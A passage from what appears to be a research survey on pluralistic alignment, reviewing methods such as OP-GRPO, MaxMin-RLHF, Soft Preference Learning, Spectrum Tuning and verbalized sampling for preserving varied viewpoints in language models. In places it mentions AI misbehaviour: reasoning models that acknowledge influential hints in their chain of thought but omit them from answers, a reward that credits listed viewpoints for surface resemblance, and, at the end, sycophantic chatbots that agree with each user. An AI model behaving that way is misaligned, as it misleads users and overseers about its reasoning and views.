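### How closely the test resembles the training

The reward and the main evaluation use different software, but both compare a reply with the same kind of machine-written list. Training exposed the trained models to thousands of these lists, so they learned to name values, rights and duties. The other models did not have this training. Fu and colleagues' prompt told them to write in paragraphs and suggested "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints". A large model that followed this prompt well would devote much of its reply to history and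 technology, which the reference list mostly leaves out.

The comparison would be fairer if GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 were asked to name the relevant values, rights and duties, with a sentence on each. GPT-4 wrote the original dataset in response to roughly that request, so newer and larger models would probably do well. Fu and colleagues did not include such a prompt among their baselines. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 37.4% gain comes from a better grasp of the issues and how much from knowing better what answer is expected.

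The gain also depends on the entailment model. With a different one, the trained 3B model still led Modular Pluralism by 43.1 to 31.4 on situations with five references. Fu and colleagues say that their method wins in every configuration, but on the harder situations, which have ten references, it at best tied, scoring 25.8 to Modular Pluralism's 26.0.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues make a more basic objection, that ValuePrism is "ungrounded in real human data". They argue that checking a reply against a predefined set of values doesn't estimate the Overton window, because no one has established which people hold which views.

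The same general approach has a firmer basis when someone can check the answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3 8B to give several answers in one response and rewarded it for each correct one. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, the model's coverage score was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer. But its first answer was right less often, 42% of the time compared with 50%. On programming tasks, the first answer improved along with the rest, so giving a wider range of answers doesn't always make the best single answer worse. No dataset can supply a list of correct positions on car-free streets, so any reward for covering them will depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the list.

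### What the small models learned

The results show that small models can learn to list many relevant considerations without being asked. Even Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 19.5 to 43.9 on the entailment score. The reward seems to matter more than the imitation training before it. When Fu and colleagues used the untrained similarity model and the simpler matching, the 3B model scored 30.1 on five-reference situations, slightly below the 33.2 it got from prompting alone.

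The trained 8B model scored only half a point higher than the 3B model on the entailment measure, but it did much better on OvertonBench's questions. Perhaps both had learned the dataset's way of listing considerations about equally well, while unfamiliar questions depended more on what each model knew. This is only a guess, because the models differ in generation as well as size.

The published examples give reason to doubt that the models understand the viewpoints they list. One example is about playing video games instead of working when there is no work to do. It belongs to the set with five references, but the trained model listed ten perspectives, so at least half could not have matched a reference. The ten include separate entries for autonomy, the right to leisure and the right to privacy, which all amount to letting people spend their free time as they like.

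Several of the ten also ignore the situation. In one, the objection is that gaming may keep people from working, although there is no work. The summary then describes a duty to put tasks before leisure, "especially when there's no immediate need for work". A person who held that view would say the duty is weaker when there is nothing to do. One example can't show how common such mistakes are, but the reward can't discourage them, because it credits a line for resembling a reference, whether or not the line follows from anything.

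Researchers could test whether the viewpoints are coherent by taking one from these lists and asking the model follow-up questions about it, but Fu and colleagues didn't do this. A model with 3 billion parameters might be able to state ten viewpoints in a sentence each but elaborate on very few of them.

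## Training and sampling methods that preserve the spread of answers

OP-GRPO trains a model to put many viewpoints into each reply, but distributional pluralism requires the replies to differ from one another. Developers who want that must prevent training from concentrating the replies on one answer, or undo the concentration afterwards. They can do this by changing the raters' labels, the reward, the training objective, or how they sample replies from the trained model.

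### Keeping raters' disagreements in the labels

When several people rate the same reply, developers often merge their ratings into one label before training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how this merging affects the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply disagreed in about 85% of cases.

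The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o mini scored the results. The table shows the average change from the untrained models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
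| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. A five-point rating scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than a two-point version of the same ratings (−0.242 versus −0.198), and a three-point scale fell in between.

Some of the 53% may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, a majority vote gives at most one for each of the 1,761 replies, and requiring unanimity leaves perhaps 260. Ali and colleagues equalized the amount of data when they compared social groups, but the main paper doesn't mention doing so for this comparison. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also gives one label per reply and did almost as well as keeping everything. Unlike a majority vote, an average moves when a minority objects strongly. So the experiment is good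 evidence for letting minority raters influence the label, but weaker evidence for recording how raters split.

It also provides little evidence about the spread of answers. The researchers sampled at temperature zero and measured toxicity, and a less toxic model could still give every resident the same opinion. Adding emotional awareness as a second training goal shrank the toxicity reduction from −0.243 to −0.159. Even if labels record a 60/40 split perfectly, training with β = 0.1 still leads to a 98/2 split in the replies.

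### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed how pooled comparisons hide differences between raters, and proposed distributional preference learning to address this. Their reward model returns a probability distribution over scores for each reply instead of a single score. It is trained on the same comparisons and doesn't need labels for which group each rater belongs to.

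Suppose 60 of 100 residents would rate a one-sided reply about cars 9 out of 10, the other 40 would rate it 0, and everyone would rate a balanced reply 5. The one-sided reply has the higher average, 5.4, so a reward model that predicts average ratings scores it higher. A reward model that predicts the whole range of ratings also shows that people disagree about the reply. A cautious developer could score each reply by the low end of its range, which puts the balanced reply ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a cautious rule of this kind made the reward model less likely to favor harmful replies to jailbreaks.

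But the rule reduces the range to a single number, and training then pushes the chatbot towards the reply with the highest number. The method identifies contested replies, but it doesn't make the chatbot give several answers. The cautious rule may even make things worse on contested questions, because it penalizes every reply that takes a side.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar preferences. The chatbot then learns to maximize

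(lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

so training always works on behalf of the group that is currently doing worst. The paper tested this on GPT-2, with preferences about sentiment and conciseness, and on Tulu 2 7B. Later researchers have reported drawbacks. According to *MPO* (2025), competing objectives make the training unstable, and the extra reward models make it expensive. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method's replies scored worse with a minority as the minority's share of the data shrank. Presumably a small group supplies too few comparisons for a good reward model, which means that the protection is weakest where a group most needs it.

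Even when MaxMin-RLHF works, it can protect a group's welfare without keeping that group's answer available. Suppose supporters of car-free streets score reply A (expand them) at 1 and reply B (keep current access) at 0, opponents do the reverse, and both groups score a balanced reply C at 0.7. If the chatbot always gives C, each group gets 0.7. If it alternates between A and B, each group averages 0.5. Leaving the KL penalty aside, MaxMin-RLHF will therefore always give C, and neither group's preferred answer will appear.

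If both groups scored C at only 0.4, alternating between A and B would score higher, and each would appear half the time, regardless of how many residents supported it. A group's answer survives only if its members dislike the alternatives enough. A minority that didn't mind the alternatives much could lose its answer entirely with little drop in its reward, and neighbors who might have learned from that answer could lose it too.

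### Separate weights for variety and imitation

Slocum and colleagues change the training objective itself. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) = −Σ π(*y*) ln π(*y*) is the entropy of the chatbot's replies, which is higher when they are more varied. H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(*y*) ln π_ref(*y*) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the chatbot gives replies that were unlikely before training. An ordinary KL penalty gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning, their method, gives them separate weights and maximizes

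average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The best policy is then

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*)^(β/α) × exp(*r*(*y*)/α) / *Z*

The entropy weight, α, controls how sharply training exaggerates differences in reward. The ratio of the cross-entropy weight, β, to α controls how much the old distribution counts. Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF. The table applies the formula to raters who split 60/40 in favor of reply A, with β fixed at 0.1.

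| α | Share of A if it was 50% before training | Share of A if it was 10% before training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |

With α = 1, the chatbot comes close to the raters' split from either starting point. Under ordinary RLHF with β = 1, a reply that began at 10% would rise only to 14%, because training would keep the chatbot close to its old distribution.

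The old distribution also keeps nonsense rare, though. If a garbled reply was a million times less likely than a good one before training, α = 1 and β = 0.1 reduce that factor to about four, and any further penalty has to come from the reward. Slocum and colleagues found that quality falls as α rises, and they suggest this is also because some of the disagreement they preserve is rating error. Their best results came from values of α between that of ordinary RLHF and 1, so in practice developers would still have to give the majority view more than its share.

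They tested the DPO version of the method on Mistral 7B, comparing 16 replies to each of 500 prompts on three measures of diversity and three of quality. For all nine pairings of these measures, the method offered a better trade-off than an ordinary DPO model at raised temperatures, and for six it also beat the other sampling techniques they tried. On the hardest problems from a set of grade-school mathematics, it did 10% better than ordinary DPO when each model had 128 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. More varied answers can therefore be a disadvantage for a user who asks only once, who usually wants the most probable answer.

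### Answers the model never produces

In Slocum and colleagues' formula, an answer with zero probability before training stays at zero for any positive α and β, because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities. Raising the temperature also leaves such an answer at zero.

Language models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability causes nearly the same problem. Reinforcement learning rewards only the replies the chatbot writes during training. If one reply in a million proposes letting taxis with disabled passengers through, and the chatbot writes 64 replies to the prompt, the reward model has less than a 1 in 15,000 chance of ever scoring that proposal. Human raters can't help if they compare only replies written by models. Better labels and fairer rewards change how training treats existing replies but don't add new ones.

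The remedy depends on why the answer is missing. Kirsten and colleagues showed that models can produce many answers that they almost never give, and a different request may be enough to elicit those. If the model lacks the answer, someone has to supply it in the training data or the prompt.

### Training on tasks with varied answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collect more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, people's ratings of chatbots, poems, and draws from random number generators. They train a base model on some of these tasks. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs, with any inputs they need, such as the survey question.

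The model learns by predicting the outputs, and its loss on each is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that output. If 70% of the people in a task answer A and the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average loss is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = 0.7. A model trained in this way does best by matching the shares, whereas ordinary preference training rewards it for favoring the most popular answer. The researchers go through the data only once, since repetition would encourage the model to memorize particular outputs.

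They trained Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B and tested them on tasks from held-out sources. In one test, models gave 100 replies to each of 22 prompts with many checkable answers. The trained Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for Google's own chat version, and the trained Llama gave 37.4, compared with 24.0 for its chat version. On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, the trained Gemma's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.077, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the chat version. Across all 21 comparisons with base models, the trained models matched the target distribution better in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one.

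Much of this seems to come from the varied data. When Sorensen and colleagues trained the models on tasks with single right answers instead, the average number of valid answers was 12.7, compared with 21.8 for an equal amount of varied data.

Many of the examples contain one person's answers to several questions, so training also teaches the model to predict later answers from earlier ones. This is closer to modeling a viewpoint than matching the distribution of answers to each question separately, but the gain was small. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the trained Gemma predicted the next one correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the chat version.

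But the trained models aren't very good chatbots. They were about as capable overall as their base models and generally less capable than the chat versions. They often ignored instructions such as "In five words", and the trained Gemma model did no better than its base model on one of two sets of open-ended chat prompts. Sorensen and colleagues consider the possibility that the two goals conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each.

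### Temperature and verbalized sampling

Users and developers who can't retrain a model can still change how they sample from it. A temperature of *t* raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*t*. If a chatbot favors one survey option over another by 58 to 1, a temperature of 2 reduces the odds to about 7.6 to 1, and the less likely option appears 12% of the time instead of 2%.

This works for a one-letter answer but not for a long reply, because any token could be garbage. If one token in a thousand is garbage, a 300-token reply has a 26% chance of containing at least one. If a higher temperature raises the rate to one in a hundred, the chance is 95%. At a temperature of 1.4, one of Slocum and colleagues' DPO models began a story about a doctor at an airport and ended in fragments of computer code. A smaller increase in temperature may change only the wording, as Kirsten and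 colleagues found when their model kept naming the same people.

Verbalized sampling is a way of prompting a model for varied answers. The user requests five responses, each with a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. To get unusual answers, the user can instead request only responses with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text. They argue that a model trained to give the most typical answer will still give it, but that the most typical answer to a request for several responses with probabilities is a varied set. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Ordinary requests mostly produced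 California and Texas.

On creative writing tasks, replies from models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with verbalized sampling as with ordinary prompting. The method also improved human ratings by 25.7% and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality dropped when they requested too many responses at once.

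In verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities may help less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid ones. Adding probabilities to that request reduced coverage to 87.2%, and Zhang and colleagues' original prompt covered 77.6%. With Llama 8B, adding probabilities helped slightly. These questions tested only coverage, but the probabilities are meant to help with the proportions of different answers.

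For a contested question, the output is a short list of replies, each with a number. If the app shows a resident the whole list, she gets something like an Overton response. If the app picks one reply at random, weighted by the numbers, different residents get different answers, in proportions that are only as accurate as the model's estimates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that language models are poorly calibrated with numbers. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training made two larger models better at estimating public opinion. The numbers may therefore be usable as a rough guide, but they can't replace a survey.

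### Random starting points from the web

PRISM, a system from February 2026, gives the model new material to work with. It is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of human preferences, and to *PRISM* (2026), an October paper about training models to sample more varied solutions. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, describe how it answers a question:

1. It picks three nouns at random and searches the web for each.
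2. It extracts the main ideas from the question and from the pages it finds.
3. It links these ideas in a graph, by applying a mechanism from one field to another, blending two ideas or setting them against each other.
4. The model reads a written version of the graph and answers the question.

PRISM starts each run with different nouns, which should lead to different answers. On NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct replies in a set, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 2.65 to 3.41 and Qwen3 4B's from 3.09 to 4.48. But another table in the same paper gives Qwen3 4B a score of 5.05 without PRISM and 5.48 with it, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the setup. The graph made almost no difference on this test, where searching without it scored 4.38 and the full system scored 4.42. The graph helped more with generating research ideas, where the novelty score rose from 0.49 to 0.57.

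Random nouns easily produce novelty, so the researchers also tested PRISM on rare diseases, where an answer can be wrong. They replaced the nouns with search topics suggested by simulated medical specialists. The correct disease was among the first ten suggestions in 52% of cases, compared with 32% for the model alone, and it came first in 22% instead of 16%. Web search without the graph made the model slightly worse. With PRISM, the correct disease's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.92, which Tu and colleagues accept as a tradeoff for a longer list. The real decline may be smaller, because the average presumably includes only cases where the disease made the list, and PRISM added difficult ones.

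These results show that outside text can supply correct answers that the model alone misses, but not that PRISM would find the reasonable positions on car-free streets. A search for "lighthouse" or "yeast" might suggest an original analogy about traffic, but it is unlikely to reveal what residents who can't walk far think. The system must also run several searches and build a graph for each reply, and it may pick up misinformation.

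### Combining predictions for different groups

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a country's demographic makeup to estimate how its people would divide on a multiple-choice question. The system groups people by age and gender, and also by education, religion or ethnicity if a language model identifies these as relevant to the question. One group might be young women with a university degree. For each group, a model invents a typical person and several perspectives that people in the group might hold. Another model then assigns a probability to every answer based on each perspective. The system averages these probabilities within each group, then across groups.

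The researchers tested it on 28,763 combinations of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA, using four open models. Across this test and a separate one on health and environment questions, its Jensen-Shannon distance from the real survey answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism. With Qwen2.5 7B, the distance on the full GlobalOpinionQA set was 0.268, compared with 0.355 for Modular Pluralism and 0.391 for a prompt that only named the country. These distances can't be compared directly with the Spectrum Tuning figures, which are divergences.

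Generating several perspectives per group, rather than one, brought the system's answers closer to real survey answers. Across the groups with survey data, about 79% of the total, the average distance with Qwen2.5 7B was 0.267 with several perspectives and 0.381 with one. The better national figures therefore don't come merely from errors in different groups canceling out.

Surprisingly, giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting each by its share of the population. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by population gave more influence to the worse predictions. Equal weighting compensates for this, but it's a poor principle for representing a real city. It also can't recover an answer that every perspective gives zero probability.

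The full run took about 17 hours, roughly the same as Modular Pluralism, but the smaller set of health and environment questions took three times as long as with Modular Pluralism. Using a larger model to invent the people and perspectives made the predictions worse. Training on real survey data can give better predictions, but not reliably. A method by Cao and colleagues that trains on answers to other survey questions scored 0.217 with Mistral 7B, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism (lower is better). With Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 0.539, compared with 0.270 for Demographic Pluralism.

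The output is a set of percentages for prewritten answers. To use them in a chatbot, a developer would have to pick one answer at random, weighted by the percentages, and have a model argue for it, or show the resident the percentages. The perspectives generated along the way contain reasons, but Wu and colleagues checked only the percentages against real people.

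## Several viewpoints in reasoning tasks

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can compare several viewpoints without a separate system to supply them. But a view that appears in the chain of thought can still be left out of the answer. If a resident asks whether the city should close more streets to cars, a model might write two pages about clean air, disabled access and trade for local shops, then answer only that it should. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar loss when it measured how often reasoning models acknowledged hints that had influenced them. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two most consistent models, acknowledged them in 95.5% of its chains of thought but in only 72.5% of its answers.

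Developers can lose more views when they combine a model's answers from several runs. Self-consistency, a common method for improving accuracy, has a model answer the same question several times and returns the most common final answer. If six of ten replies favor more car-free streets and four favor keeping current car access, a resident who asked sees only the first view, just as she would if all ten had agreed.

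Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B otherwise. A majority vote among 11 replies picks A about 75% of the time, and one among 101 replies about 98%. Voting therefore removes most of the model's mistakes when A is the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, but when A is a position on car-free streets, it removes most of the minority view, about as thoroughly as preference training with β = 0.1 would. This is easier to undo than the effect of training, because voting doesn't change the model. The system could report the 60–40 split and give an argument from each side, as long as it made clear that the split describes the model's replies and not the views of the city's residents.

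### Telling viewpoints apart

A model that can't tell two viewpoints apart is unlikely to keep both. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested this skill with 762 short opinions on 100 topics. The opinions came from Kialo, a website where users list arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, at about 100 words each, borrowing style and details from Reddit comments. The researchers then set three tasks, with 500 examples of each:

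- count the distinct opinions in a paragraph made of several passages, some of which express the same opinion
- match a passage to the opinion it came from, given all the opinions on that topic
- decide whether a mixed paragraph is mostly for or mostly against the claim

The table shows results for five of the 12 models, all from 2024 or 2025, and for people.

| | Exact count | Average error in count | Correct opinion | Correct side | Overall stance |
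|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.2% | 1.25 | 72.2% | 80.4% | 55.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 85.6% |

People beat every model by a clear margin in three of the five columns, though Nie and colleagues state this without limiting it to those columns. Two of the models had a smaller average error in counting than people, and one picked the correct side slightly more often. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning models from the same family as Qwen2.5 32B, both judged overall stance better than it did, but neither was much better at counting. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 29.6% on overall stance, where guessing would get about 50%, so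 it presumably often failed to give a usable answer.

When models miscounted opinions, they usually counted too many. On the 47 paragraphs that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. One paragraph had eight passages but only four opinions, since four of the passages said in different words that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. An LLM judge that makes the same mistake would credit a repetitive overview of car-free streets with viewpoints it doesn't contain.

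In the matching task, models usually chose the right side but often the wrong reason. For example, they confused the claim that trophy hunting helps conservation with the claim that it benefits local communities, because the passage mentioned both. Some of these errors are debatable, since people counted the opinions correctly only 44% of the time, which suggests that the boundaries between Kialo's opinions are not always clear.

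Concessions seem to have caused many of the errors about overall stance. For example, a passage might mention the health risks of legal cannabis before arguing for legalization, and models would label it as opposed. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 20 had this structure. Nie and colleagues don't report how common it was in the other paragraphs, so the evidence that it caused the errors is incomplete. The task also defines the correct stance as the one most of the passages take. A model does well by reducing a mixed paragraph to one side, which is nearly the opposite of Overton pluralism.

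### Reasoning in several roles

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, used a method called MultiRole-R1 to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to reason from several viewpoints. For each question, a model first invents roles likely to disagree, such as a shopkeeper and a cyclist. It reasons several times in each role, and a majority vote picks that role's answer. The researchers then join the reasoning of three roles into one long chain and train the model to imitate 2,700 such chains. The vote makes each role more consistent, but it also removes disagreement within a role, such as between two shopkeepers.

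Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

*R* = δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity

where δ sets the balance between the two. The diversity score averages eight measures of wording and sentence structure, such as vocabulary and variation in sentence length. A model could therefore raise it without adding a new viewpoint.

The training questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, BBQ (a test of social bias) and ETHICS (a set of moral judgments). Wang and colleagues define accuracy in two ways. For GlobalOpinionQA, each role has its own correct answer. A model answering as a Nigerian, for example, is accurate if its answer matches the one recorded for Nigeria. This is close to steerable pluralism, except that one answer has to represent a whole country. For BBQ and ETHICS, the roles vote and the researchers compare the winner with a single correct answer, so a role that dissents for a good reason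 can only lower the score.

| Model | BBQ | GlobalOpinionQA | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.5% → 94.5% | 32.6% → 49.1% | 51.8% → 66.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.9% → 95.6% | 38.4% → 49.1% | 62.5% → 75.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 85.0% → 97.5% | 36.8% → 54.0% | 73.6% → 86.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.7% → 97.0% | 42.1% → 51.7% | 72.3% → 82.0% |

The table compares accuracy under ordinary step-by-step prompting with accuracy after MultiRole-R1 training. The average gain was 14.1 percentage points. The diversity score also rose, for example from 61.0 to 89.9 for Qwen3 8B on GlobalOpinionQA. Accuracy improved even on mathematics problems that were not used in training. But the diversity reward itself added little to accuracy. Models trained the same way without it scored only about 0.9 points lower on average across these three datasets, and the smallest model did better on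 ETHICS without it.

Wang and colleagues counted how many different multiple-choice options each chain of reasoning reached, to check that the models had gained perspectives and not just more varied wording. The average rose from 1 to 2.07 on GlobalOpinionQA, to 1.41 on ETHICS and to 1.44 on BBQ. Reinforcement learning without the diversity reward had reduced the GlobalOpinionQA average from 1.91 to 1.73, so the reward seemed to prevent some narrowing.

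The number of different options chosen is only a rough measure of viewpoints, however. If the shopkeeper and the cyclist both choose "expand", one for foot traffic and the other for safety, they count as one opinion. Two roles that answer "very important" and "somewhat important" count as two, although they may have the same reasons. BBQ and ETHICS also accept only one correct answer per question, so every additional option counts as a mistake.

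### Conversations inside a chain of thought

Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueReason*, trained QwQ-32B to reason in the form of a conversation. For each problem, the model sets a scene, such as a "Quantum Café", and invents characters with different expertise who discuss the problem until they agree. The researchers tested it by joining up to ten unrelated mathematics or science questions into one prompt. With one question, the dialogue model scored 86.9%, slightly below the original QwQ-32B's 88.1%. With ten, it scored 78.6%, compared with 75.1% for the original. On questions from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it scored 37.7%, compared with 26.7%.

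This is useful for long prompts, but it is weak evidence about viewpoints. The original model sometimes answered the first question and ignored the rest, or drifted between questions, and separate scenes would help with both problems even if all the characters thought alike. The dialogue model had also received extra training. Shu and colleagues give only one example of a question that calls for different perspectives. The model assigned each perspective to a character, but nobody measured how faithful or complete the characters were.

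Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models hold such conversations without being told to. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with chat models from the same families on 8,262 problems, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count how often each chain of thought changed perspective, among other behaviors. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 21 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to change perspective more than once, and QwQ-32B was 38 points more likely than Qwen2.5 32B.

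The judge also estimated how many speakers each text seemed to contain, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each speaker, and assigned every word to one of them. In a chain of thought about rewriting a single sentence, it found seven speakers, including one who proposed ideas and another who objected to adding anything new.

Kim and colleagues compared the judge with a human rater on changes of perspective and found agreement of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. They also gave the judge the transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four.

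That is decent accuracy, but every debate had at least two real speakers. The test can't show whether the judge would invent speakers in a text by one author who raises objections to her own argument, and a chain of thought may be much more like that kind of text. The judge was also told to count any move to a different idea or approach as a change of perspective. "Let me try subtraction instead" would count, though it hardly expresses a viewpoint in the way an opinion on car-free streets does.

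These shifts seem to help models search for answers. Kim and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. When they amplified a component of a small reasoning model's internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. They also trained Qwen2.5 3B on the puzzle, rewarding only correct, properly formatted answers, and its reasoning came to include more questions and more conflict between approaches. Reconciliation hardly increased, since the training did not reward the model for preserving a rejected approach once it had found an answer.

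### Fewer solutions after training on checkable answers

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained the same base model on the same puzzle with the same type of algorithm, and measured which solutions it found. Many Countdown problems have several solutions, which a program can list in full. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 replies fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The untrained model found only 9.7%, because it rarely followed the required format, so training first widened the range and then narrowed it. This share halved even on problems the model could solve throughout. These were separate training runs, but together they suggest that a model's reasoning can sound more like a debate while its solutions become less varied.

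Most of the loss happened at the first step. For openings that the trained model had almost stopped using, it reached a valid solution 1.8% of the time on its own. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, it succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% at the earlier stage, so it had become better at completing these solutions even though it now rarely started them.

The ModeBench benchmark extends the evidence to five kinds of task, including coloring a graph and planning a purchase of ingredients. Its software checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that two correct replies to the same problem use different solutions. Training Qwen2.5 3B on checkable answers reduced this probability in 14 of 15 comparisons.

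The proposed explanation for the narrowing is a feedback loop. Every correct solution earns the same reward, but the model produces common ones more often, so training reinforces them more often and makes them even more common. In theory, a KL penalty would keep equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. In the ModeBench experiments, a stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy.

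The same researchers tested seven large models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On average, the models' correct answers were only as varied as a set of 1.17 to 1.47 equally common solutions. Asking for more replies helped little. Even after 512 replies per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol had found less than 2% of the known solutions to the Python problems. The researchers could not compare these models with their untrained versions, so the results don't explain why the answers are narrow. All five models tested with explicit reasoning turned off solved fewer problems, but the effect on variety was inconsistent. Correct answers became more varied for Grok 4.3 and less varied for GPT-5.6 Sol.

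Developers can avoid some of the narrowing. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution that a model found during training and had it practice all of them equally. With Qwen2.5 0.5B, the chance that two correct replies differed rose from 0.4% under ordinary training to 38%, and the chance of at least one correct reply in eight rose from 44% to 75%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) partly attributes the narrowing to continued practice with problems that a model can already solve. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems it had never solved, it became more likely than its base model to solve difficult problems at least once in 256 attempts. Training on easier problems had the opposite effect.

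### From puzzles to contested questions

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on disagreement more directly. They asked models to predict what share of human annotators would, for instance, call a post hateful. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it with chat models of the same sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

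On posts that split the annotators fairly evenly, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer didn't help significantly. But asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. The problem therefore seems to come from training on questions with one right answer rather than from reasoning itself. The evidence is indirect, because the four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output rather than through reinforcement learning of their own.

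Ni and colleagues also found that asking a model for the percentage worked far better than sampling ten answers and counting them. This was almost inevitable because their sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, a well-informed model should answer "hateful" to that prompt all ten times. A prompt for sampling how opinion divides should instead ask the model to answer as one person would.

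The feedback loop probably carries over to contested questions, since it requires only that several answers earn about the same reward and that one starts out more common. The finding about first steps may carry over too. A model that always recommends expansion might still argue well for exemptions if the prompt begins with the needs of residents who can't walk far. Researchers could test this by supplying such openings, then asking related questions and checking whether the model keeps that viewpoint or drifts back to its usual one.

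The remedy from ModeBench will be harder to apply to contested questions. To store one example of each position on car-free streets, the training software would have to detect when two replies express the same position, and models from 2024 and 2025 often classified one opinion worded four ways as several different opinions.

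## What happens to disagreement in dialogue

A model can reason through several positions on car-free streets and still drop all but one when a resident says what she thinks. Researchers call this shift towards the user's stated view sycophancy. Most tests of pluralism don't detect it because their prompts don't include anyone's opinion.

### Plural across users, agreeable to each one

Suppose again that residents split 50/30/20 among broad expansion of car-free streets, exemptions and current access. Each resident tells a chatbot her view and asks for its opinion, and the chatbot always agrees. Across all the conversations, its answers match the split exactly, so it passes the distributional test, but it has given no resident an argument against her own position.

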